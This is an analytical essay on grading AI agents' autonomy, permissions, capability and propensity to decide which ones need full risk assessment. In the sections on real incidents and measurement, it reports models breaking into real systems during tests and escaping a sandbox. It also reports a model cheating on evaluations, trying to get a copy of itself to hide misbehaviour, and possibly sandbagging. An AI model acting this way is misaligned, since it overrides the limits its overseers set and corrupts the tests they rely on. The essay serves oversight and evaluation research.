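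Suppose a developer wants the coding agent to make the login page faster. At level 1, the developer finds the slow code and the agent suggests a replacement. At level 3, the agent draws up a plan and asks whether the page must still work in old browsers. At level 4, it does the work and asks only before it changes the database. At level 5, it changes the live site and the developer reads about it in the log.

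Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and environment constant in their example to show that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. An agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy even if it is very capable, and a weak agent can run unsupervised on a simple task.

A screener can't decide which agents get a full assessment from their autonomy level alone. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy but can do almost no damage. Similarly, a summariser that ran every night without supervision would be at level 5, above the coding agent at level 4. The screener also needs to know what each agent can change, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel try to capture in their efficacy grades.

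The boundary between levels 4 and 5 may also be weaker in practice than in their definitions. A developer who receives a hundred approval requests a day may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues warn of this "rubber stamping", and add that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Even a well-behaved agent may not recognise which actions are important enough to need consent.

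The same weakness affects tests that count only what an agent achieves alone. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a level 5 agent earns money by itself, while a level 4 agent cannot because it needs one approval. A safety framework might rate the second agent as safer, although the risks would be similar once a person clicked to approve.

### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that agents carry *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its environment and its technical specification, which includes its model, prompts and tools. An independent body would issue the certificate. This could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a private company.

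To get a certificate, the developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, in which developers argue that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the results supported the case, the issuer would grant the certificate. Otherwise, it would ask for a revised agent or a better case.

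A change to the agent's specification or environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, if the developer added a tool that can alter a database, the agent should ask for approval in new situations. To renew the certificate, the developer would repeat the procedure, though the issuer could handle minor changes faster.

Certificates could also help assessors decide what to examine. Feng and colleagues suggest more rigorous tests of long-term planning for agents at levels 4 and 5. For agents at levels 2 and 3, developers might focus on how the agent decides when to ask its user for help. If the coding agent had a level 3 certificate, for instance, the company would want to know how often the agent went ahead without asking.

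Feng and colleagues' suggested test for the levels partly measures capability, which the levels were supposed to leave out. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. The testers then add more help in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. Suppose an agent runs unsupervised in a company but fails half its tasks. It would need help to pass the test, so the testers would give it a lower level despite its lack of supervision. An issuer would therefore also have to check what supervision the agent receives in normal use.

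### Limiting access while experts disagree

Stix and colleagues have a further reason for starting with permissions. They argue that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be "intuitive and ideal" for preventing a loss of control, but that policymakers can't yet use one because researchers disagree on three points:

- *Which capabilities are necessary.* The International AI Safety Report and the European code both include deception and self-replication, but only the report lists persuasion and theory of mind among the relevant capabilities.
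- *What those capabilities consist of.* Researchers disagree, for example, about whether an AI system must be able to copy itself before autonomous replication and adaptation becomes dangerous.
- *Where the critical levels lie.* In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind's comparable threshold depended on whether a model had substantially accelerated AI progress. Neither company defined its threshold by the risk of losing control.

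The disagreement about combinations of capabilities adds to the problem, because thresholds for single capabilities would miss two abilities that are dangerous only together.

Stix and colleagues recommend acting now on three things outside the model: where and for what purpose people deploy it, its affordances and its permissions. An agent may have access to a social media site, which is an affordance, without authorisation to post there, which is a permission. For each affordance, they would ask whether the task requires it and what else the agent could do with it. They would then restrict permissions to the minimum the task needs, a rule known in computer security as least privilege. They would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

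They propose these steps as safeguards, but the same questions would work in screening. The coding agent doesn't need the customer database password to make a login page faster, so the company can remove that password from the agent's machine. It could also limit the size of the trading agent's orders. These changes would reduce the danger, and one or both agents might no longer need a full assessment, which would save the company money.

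Stix and colleagues acknowledge that limits also make agents less useful, and that companies and governments will have growing incentives to relax them. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study with 35 participants, found that for people who build agents, reducing a risk often meant restricting the autonomy, adaptability or tool use that made the product an agent. Stix and colleagues also expect that future systems may persuade people to grant them more access, or find ways around the limits.

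The disagreement about capabilities is also a problem for the approach that starts from permissions, because a screener who doesn't know which capabilities matter can't be sure which permissions are safe. Terminal access, for example, is a modest risk if the model can barely write a script, but a serious one if it can find unknown flaws in other computers.

### Activities that nobody can list

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that assessors can't avoid this problem by listing everything a general-purpose agent could do and judging each activity. Conventional risk management requires a complete list of activities before deployment, but such an agent's possible activities are "not enumerable", and it may behave differently each time. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get beyond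 the experimental stage because risk assessors refuse to approve behaviour they can't characterise.

The usual answer is to narrow what the agent can do until an ordinary risk assessment can cover it. A company might make its customer service agent follow a fixed procedure and answer only from approved documents. But as Reid and colleagues point out, this confines agents to narrow, procedural work. They raise two other possibilities. People could approve each of the agent's plans instead of approving the agent once, or they could treat it like an apprentice and extend its role as evidence of good work builds up. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can hold an AI system answerable for its actions.

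This is partly a reason to grade permissions. The company can list the machines, files and accounts that its coding agent's terminal reaches, even though it can't list everything the agent might do with the terminal. The list is less informative when the tools are general-purpose. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, found that a growing share of usage went to general-purpose tools that let agents act in open settings such as the internet. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has clear uses and risks, whereas an agent with a web browser can download a necessary file or a malicious program.

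A screener who counted permissions would rank an agent with ten narrow tools above one with only a browser, even though the agent with the browser could be more dangerous. It would be safer to grade each tool by the worst thing the agent could plausibly do with it. The screener also needs to check whether an agent can add to its own tools. Reid and colleagues note that some agents can open new channels or connect to outside services while they are running, so they can gain more access than anyone approved at the design stage.

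### When the intended permissions are wrong

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models' instructions stated that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

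A screener who graded these deployments from the test plan would have recorded that the models could affect nothing outside the simulation. That grade would have been far too low, because it would have described the permissions people intended the models to have, not the ones they had. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed its past tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

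Defenders of permission-based grading can reply that the company must verify permissions before grading them. Anthropic concluded that careful checks of every route to the internet, along with live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Diana Kelley of the security company Noma Security said in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, "Don't rely on intent, rely on controls". Her employer has a commercial interest in this advice, but Anthropic's account supports it.

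Reading samples of an agent's past work would be a poor substitute for checking the connection. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that were involved in the incidents, so a random sample of 500 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Trying once to contact an outside server from a misconfigured machine could have revealed the fault before the first test.

The company can check the coding agent's permissions in the same way. Reid and colleagues recommend "containment testing", in which testers take the place of the model and try to get past its restrictions. A tester working from the coding agent's account would try to reach the internet, open folders that should be closed and change a copy of the database without approval. If the password is readable on the machine, the tester may be able to change the copy, even though the agent is instructed to ask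 first. If the tester succeeds, the company should grade the agent as able to change the database without approval.

Verification would have been less effective against the breach at Hugging Face. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's own models used a connection that was already open. A tester who checked only the known routes would have found OpenAI's environment closed. A restriction that holds a weak agent may not hold one that finds flaws better than the testers do, so screeners need to know something about an agent's capability to grade its permissions.

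They also need to know how the agent tends to behave (its propensity). Of the Anthropic models involved in the three incidents, the oldest continued its attack after there were signs that the targets were real, while the newest stopped, though it had already broken into a real system. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, but the difference suggests that two agents with the same access can pose different risks.

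## Whether the grades can be measured

Even a screener who begins with permissions needs grades for capability and propensity, and those grades are useful only if different assessors give similar ones. If one competent assessor gives the coding agent a 2 for planning and another gives it a 4, the company's decision depends on which assessor it hired. Loose wording causes some of this disagreement, as with the strict and generous profiles of the coding agent. A standard test with reproducible scores could remove the disagreement. Researchers have built such tests for planning, flexibility and the pursuit of goals, but the results can vary greatly with the testers' choices.

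### Planning and the time horizon

The best-known candidate for a planning grade is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR first hires skilled people to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

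chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(horizon ÷ task length)))

The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the coding agent has a horizon of 4 hours and b is 0.7. Its chance of success is then 94% on a 15-minute task, 80% on a 1-hour task, 50% on a 4-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which for this agent would be 1 hour. With identical data, one assessor could therefore correctly report 4 hours and another 1 hour.

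METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures a task's difficulty for people, not how long an agent can keep working, as the name might suggest, and that agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. An agent also doesn't necessarily succeed in half its attempts at each task as long as its horizon. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

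The horizon is only a proxy for planning. METR tries to exclude work that people could split into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. But a task can also take a person all day because it requires rare knowledge or a tedious search. The 2025 paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is closer to behavioural flexibility than to planning, so a profile that grades planning by the horizon partly counts flexibility twice.

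### One model with three horizons

Suppose the company turns horizons into planning grades, with a 3 starting at 2 hours, a 4 at 8 hours and a 5 at 32 hours. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval extends to both sides of the 32-hour threshold, so the model could get a 4 or a 5.

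The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend even more on the testers. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

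| How METR treats the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Planning grade on the company's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 4, but possibly 3 or 5 |
| Discards those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5, but possibly 4 |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | 5 |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures is reasonable for a customer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do. A risk assessor also wants to know about the cheating, because a model that extracts a hidden answer has found a new way to reach its goal and has shown a propensity to break rules. The profile should therefore give the time horizon without the cheating and record the rate and kinds of cheating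 separately. METR believes the rate also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so a tester who rewrites the instructions may change both the horizon and the cheating record.

METR still judged, from other test scores and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Evaluators can therefore reach a decision despite a very uncertain grade if other evidence supports the same conclusion. Some of METR's other evidence came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

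Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next set of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and described the capabilities as getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best available model moves up one step on the company's scale, a factor of four, in a little over seven months. OpenAI has already released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A planning grade should therefore have a date and name the model version.

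The open-ended tasks gave a different result. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent may be able to carry out a week-long experiment but still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running, and a single planning grade would hide that difference.

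### Hours in a test and hours at work

A horizon in hours also depends on the task suite. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to another suite and gets much longer horizons for the same models. The METR figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | METR's suite | WeirdML | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 24 minutes | 6 |
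| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 14.5 hours | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 hours | 30.6 hours | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 37.7 hours | 3 |

Both suites put the four models in the same order, but on the company's scale GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 would each get a 3 or a 4 depending on the suite. Horizons are therefore more trustworthy for ranking models than for grading a single model. A company that wants fixed grades has to choose one suite and keep using the same version. METR's own figure for GPT-5 rose when it enlarged its suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, although METR (2026) found that the new estimates generally lay within the earlier confidence intervals.

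Tests also differ from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks inside the company without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a model's training to 25% on those that involved writing code to run finished models. If the company with the coding agent relied on a published horizon, it could easily overestimate or underestimate how well the agent would do on its own projects.

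Critics think the published horizons are far too long. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long. These ratios are rough because Naam derives the benchmark horizons from a general capability index. The two estimates also use different measures of human time. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. This difference alone could reduce the ratios to about four and three, which is still enough to change a grade.

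In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed too few people and drew them from too narrow a group. He also points to differences from real work that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no other agents take part, few tasks limit resources, and very few penalize a mistake. These differences matter more for some uses than others. Office projects often involve colleagues and an unclear goal, so the horizon probably overstates how well an agent does office work. A cyberattack is more like METR's tasks in that a program can check whether the attacker got in. But mistakes matter on a defended network, where one careless step can reveal the intruder. An assessor could add alarms to the test tasks and measure how much the horizon falls.

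### Flexibility under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a natural candidate for grading behavioural flexibility. It places a system in abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The system has to act to discover what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve all the games. An agent that can only repeat routines from its training should do badly.

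On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, each obtained with a different harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game, manages what it can remember and carries out its moves. The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all providers' models alike. The higher one came from a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

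If the company gave a 4 for flexibility from 60% and a 5 from 90%, Astra would get a 4 based on the 62.7% score and a 5 based on the 99.9% score. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, which is fair because each model gets the same help. But a capability grade should reflect the best set-up, so 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do. A screener should not lower the grade because the company's own harness is poor, since a customer or the next update might supply a better one. A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room for the benchmark to show that a later model is more flexible.

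The games test whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar environment. They are less informative about an agent that knows its environment well and then finds its usual route closed. Lassiter and Bent describe a measure from navigation research that assessors could adapt for this purpose. It weights success by the length of the route:

score = success (1 or 0) × shortest route ÷ whichever is longer, the route taken or the shortest route

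Suppose an agent scores 1 for reaching its goal by the shortest route, which is 10 steps. The testers then close a door, so the shortest remaining route is 14 steps. If the agent takes 28, it scores 14 ÷ 28 = 0.5. If it keeps walking into the closed door, it scores 0. Comparing the scores before and after the change separates flexibility from general navigation skill. With the coding agent, the testers could remove a tool it normally uses and count the steps it takes to finish. They would first have to decide what the shortest solution is, which is more debatable in a software project than on a map.

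### Separating ability from effort

A low score can mean that an agent cannot do a task or that it did not use the abilities it has. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a goal it has been given. In one task, the model has to build a tall tower from blocks. Its measurements of the blocks are inexact, so it has to measure them repeatedly, compare the results and then carry out its plan.

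The researchers first test the parts of the task separately, such as measuring a block or assembling a given tower. From these results they estimate how well the model could do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully. They then compare this estimate with what it actually does:

goal-directedness = (actual result − result without trying) ÷ (result its abilities allow − result without trying)

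For example, suppose that stacking blocks at random would make a tower 10 centimetres high, and that a model is able to build one 50 centimetres high. If it builds a 34-centimetre tower, its goal-directedness is (34 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10) = 0.6. If a weaker model can build only to 30 centimetres and does so, it scores 1, the maximum, despite its shorter tower.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its raw performance. Prompts urging the model to try harder had only a moderate effect. The consistency is encouraging for grading goal pursuit because it suggests that the tests measure a lasting property of the model rather than a quirk of one task.

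The method assumes that the model does its best on the separate parts, which is a weakness for screening. If the model makes little effort there too, the researchers underestimate its abilities, and its goal-directedness looks too high. The tasks also supply the goal, so they don't show which goals an agent would pursue by itself. They don't show how it represents a goal either, which would require an experiment such as devaluation.

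Probes of an agent's internal activity, like those Arghal and colleagues used in their grid experiments, could complement this method. If an agent builds a short tower, a probe might show whether it measured the blocks carelessly or misremembered the measurements. At present, a company would probably have to assess the agent without a probe.

A simpler version of the test may be enough for the coding agent. The testers could check separately that it can read an error message, find the faulty line and write a repair, then give it a project that requires all three. If the agent stops early, its low score is partly due to a lack of effort. That should not reassure the company, because a later version of the agent may use the same abilities more fully.

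### Measuring several abilities together

A profile needs many grades, and they should be comparable across tests. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) graded the test questions before they graded the models. They wrote 18 rubrics for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a particular field or awareness of what one doesn't know, and used a language model to apply them to each question. Adding two small numbers would be near the bottom of the reasoning scale, and a problem that requires a long proof would be near the top.

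The researchers then measure how a model's success rate falls as the demand on one scale rises. Its ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time. This is similar to METR's time horizon, but uses rated difficulty instead of human hours. The model's abilities on all the scales form its profile. A separate statistical model uses the demands of a new question to predict whether the AI model will answer it correctly. For example, if an AI model's ability in logical reasoning is 3 and a question demands 5, it will probably fail, even if it scores well on knowledge of the subject.

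Zhou and colleagues tried this on 15 language models and 63 tasks. Their predictions were better than those of methods that use only the text of the questions, especially on new kinds of task. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for well-known models such as GPT-4o. This is the strongest evidence that a profile can predict performance as well as describe past scores. The method also makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement, because an assessor who doubts a grade can look up how the questions were rated and repeat the ratings.

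The method cannot yet grade agents. Most of its tasks are questions with a checkable answer, and none of the 18 scales covers autonomy or acting on the world through tools. A language model applies the rubrics consistently, but if it rates a type of question as too hard or too easy, it will probably repeat the mistake every time. Extending the method to agents would require rubrics for demands such as recovering from a failed step or working for a long time without help, and many tasks that make those demands to different degrees.

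The OECD relies more on expert judgement. Its AI Capability Indicators, still in beta, describe five levels in each of nine domains, including language, problem solving, creativity and robotic intelligence. Experts reviewed existing tests and example systems, then chose the description that fitted best. The published levels for language models are from the time of GPT-4o and are now outdated, but they illustrate how hard it is to combine several qualities in one grade.

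On the problem-solving scale, language models can handle problems described in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but the OECD places the kinds of problems they could handle nearer to level 1. An assessor who graded communication and one who graded difficulty would give the same model different levels. The social scale has a similar problem, with GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both at level 2. GPT-4o remembers past exchanges well but has no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and some identity but is worse at solving social problems.

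Zhou and colleagues' scales each describe a narrower demand than the OECD's levels do, and the profile has predicted results on new tasks. The OECD's levels are easier for a minister or a company board to understand, and they include robots. A screener could use descriptions in the OECD's style to explain a grade, but should keep the underlying qualities separate when assigning it.

### Weak set-ups, recognised tests and easy tasks

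The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much the set-up matters. Getting a system's best performance in a test, known as *elicitation*, takes time. METR first tries a model on a small set of tasks, chooses suitable software for it and fixes faults unrelated to its abilities. It then runs the main suite, about a thousand runs in all. It checks whether the model had enough computing budget, and several people review the runs that may contain cheating. METR estimates that the whole process takes at least one or two weeks. A company can't do this as a quick check on every agent, so it will often have to use the underlying model's grade and test only what its own tools add.

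Poor elicitation makes a grade too low, which is the more dangerous error in screening. Training on tasks similar to those in the test can make it too high. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's earlier suite had only 14 tasks in an important range of task lengths, many of them cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. One or two more successes could raise a model's time horizon considerably. Developers have commercial reasons to train models on these subjects, so a longer horizon may not mean that planning has improved as much in other areas. The new cybersecurity skill would still be real, and a screener should record it under cybersecurity.

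A model that recognises a test can distort its grades. It could behave well to appear safe, or deliberately do badly at something dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Writing about the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi suspects sandbagging and thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. A company that uses one language model to grade another should take this possibility seriously, although his impressions are not a controlled test.

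METR finds the open misbehaviour fairly reassuring, because people noticed the cheating, which suggests that they would also notice something worse. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A lower propensity grade could therefore mean either that a model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better, and the grade alone isn't enough to tell which. METR adds that a standard test before release isn't enough either, because the tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

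Test suites also run out of hard tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the interval around its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee reports. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." The human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 suite that take a person eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. It therefore warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

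This is a bigger problem for ranking the best models than for screening. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview doesn't show whether it can do much longer tasks than Opus 4.6. But the lower end of the interval is 8.5 hours, so a company that assesses every agent with a horizon above 8 hours would know to assess it. An easy test becomes useless for screening only when harmless and dangerous agents all pass it.

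### Agreement between assessors

Some dimensions have no test that produces a number, so a person has to apply a rubric. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) grades agents from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once while they are working for a user and once while they are idle. To limit disagreement between raters, each level has a yes-or-no test, and the rater must record the evidence for the chosen level and the reason for not awarding the next one. To reach level 4 when idle, an agent must do something on its own initiative after testers remove every schedule, prompt and outside event.

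Working alone, Presgraves graded six systems, five of them from documents. He is the developer of the sixth, a companion program called Airi, which got by far the highest grades. He discloses this conflict of interest and says the agreement between raters is unknown. Raters could also disagree about how the rule for idle agents applies to Airi. A timer wakes Airi regularly, and Presgraves argues that the timer only provides computing time while the program's internal state determines what it does. He acknowledges that a rater who rejected this distinction would give the affected dimensions at most a 2, where he gives a 4, so two raters could differ by two levels even if they agreed on every observation.

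A formula doesn't necessarily remove such judgements. Lassiter and Bent describe a Tool Dexterity Index, which gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. Suppose the coding agent has ten opportunities. An assessor counts seven best uses, one misuse and two cases in which it ignored a better tool, for a score of (7 − 1 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.5. Another assessor thinks those two choices were also best, and gets (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8.

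The company could measure the disagreement before it relies on the grades. Two assessors would grade the same 20 agents separately, using the same evidence. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects their agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters grade 20 agents for autonomy and give the same grade to 14 of them, an agreement of 0.70. If both raters give most agents a 3, they might agree 55% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.70 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or about 0.33, which is much weaker agreement than 0.70 suggests. Weighted kappa suits ordered grades better because it counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 1 and 4.

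The company should also count how often the two assessors would make the same decision about a full assessment. They might disagree about whether the coding agent's planning deserves a 4 or a 5 and still both want a full assessment. If only one of them would send an agent for full assessment, they should compare their evidence for the disputed grade and run the test most likely to settle it. Until then, the profile should record the range, such as "3 to 4", instead of an average.

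## Which combination of grades should trigger a full assessment

A trigger turns an agent's grades into a yes-or-no decision about whether to run a full assessment. Different rules for doing this can select different agents, so two assessors who agree on every grade can still disagree about which agent to assess.

### Four possible rules

Let g₁, g₂, …, gₙ be an agent's grades on n dimensions. The cut-offs c and k are numbers that the company chooses.

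| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total | g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ ≥ c | The grades add up to at least c |
| Any grade | max(g₁, …, gₙ) ≥ k | At least one grade is k or higher |
| Every grade | min(g₁, …, gₙ) ≥ k | No grade is below k |
| Minimum profile | gᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every i | Each grade is high enough for a particular threat scenario |

In the last rule, mᵢ is the lowest grade on dimension i at which an agent could cause the harm in the scenario. If the scenario doesn't require dimension i, mᵢ is 0.

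Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose none of these rules, but their four published profiles show how much the results can differ. The grades below are for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, in that order.

| System | Grades | Total | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3, 1, 2, 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3, 3, 4, 3 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
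| Waymo | 4, 4, 4, 2 | 14 | 4 | 2 |

If a full assessment requires a total grade of at least 14, only Waymo's driverless car qualifies. If it requires every grade to be at least 3, only Claude qualifies, because Waymo's car has a 2 for generality. If it requires at least one grade of 4 or higher, both qualify. A company that can pay for only one full assessment would therefore assess the car under the first rule and Claude under the second, on the same evidence.

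Under the minimum-profile rule, which systems need a full assessment depends on the harm. If a machine could injure bystanders before anyone can intervene, the minimum might be autonomy 4 and efficacy 4, which only Waymo meets. If an agent could run an online fraud that involves several kinds of work, the minimum might be 3, 3, 4 and 3, which only Claude meets. If a chatbot could coach someone through a dangerous procedure, generality 3 might be enough, and both language models meet that. These minimums are invented, but anyone who disputes one can point to the step in the scenario that makes it too high or too low.

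The other three rules can be rewritten as lists of minimum profiles, which makes their assumptions easier to see. "Every grade at least 3" is a single profile of four 3s. "Any grade at least 4" is four profiles, each with a 4 on one dimension and no other requirement. "Total at least 14" is 80 profiles, one for each way four grades from 0 to 5 can add up to 14. One of the 80 is autonomy 5, efficacy 0, goal complexity 5 and generality 4, which describes an agent that can only observe. A company that adopts this rule treats all 80 profiles as equally good reasons for an assessment, and it probably hasn't looked at most of them.

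### Why adding grades is unsafe

Adding the grades also treats the levels as quantities, although they only rank written descriptions. Level 3 for generality is higher than level 2, but nobody has established by how much, and any other rising series of numbers would give the same order. Someone who considers the step from closely related tasks to several domains unusually large could relabel levels 3, 4 and 5 as 5, 6 and 7, which would change the total for any agent graded at those levels.

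| System | Original total | Generality after relabelling | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Waymo | 14 | 2 | 14 |

Waymo was one point ahead of Claude and is now one point behind, although neither system has changed and each still fits the same descriptions. The order of the top two therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. An average has the same problem, because it is the total divided by the number of dimensions. Weights don't solve it either, because they change how much a whole dimension counts but still treat every step within it as equal.

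A single cut-off for all dimensions causes a milder version of the problem. After the relabelling, ChatGPT-3.5 has a 5 for generality, so "any grade at least 4" would select it too. The company can avoid this by giving each dimension its own cut-off and stating it in words, such as "works in several domains that need different cognitive abilities". The rule then selects the same systems however the levels are numbered. The company can't do this with a cut-off for a total, because it doesn't correspond to any one description. Dung's test for "more agency" also gives the same results after relabelling, since it compares systems one dimension at a time, but it leaves Waymo and Claude unranked.

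Researchers could justify adding the grades together if they had followed many agents and measured how much each step up on each dimension raised the rate of harm. They could then assign points to each step in proportion to that increase, and check whether combinations of steps had effects that a sum would miss. Without such measurements, the total reflects an opinion about how much each dimension matters, though it may seem more objective than that.

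### How existing rubrics combine grades

Several published rubrics use averages all the same. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a system for monitoring AI agents while they run, which they developed at the bank Barclays. It includes an Agency-Risk Index with three dimensions: autonomy, adaptability (changing behaviour in response to feedback) and continuity (keeping information between sessions). Assessors score four criteria for each dimension from 0 to 3, which gives twelve scores:

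index = sum of the twelve scores ÷ 36

Index cut-offs at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 divide agents into four tiers, and those in higher tiers receive more monitoring. Wang and colleagues weight the dimensions equally because each poses a different challenge. In their example, a highly autonomous agent that can't adapt poses a qualitatively different risk from a highly adaptive one without memory. But averaging the dimensions can give agents with different risks the same index. An agent that creates its own goals, delegates to other agents and makes every decision alone gets the full 12 points for autonomy. If it has no other points, its index is 12 ÷ 36 = 0.33. An agent with an elaborate memory that needs a person's approval for every action could also get 0.33, which would put both in the second-lowest tier.

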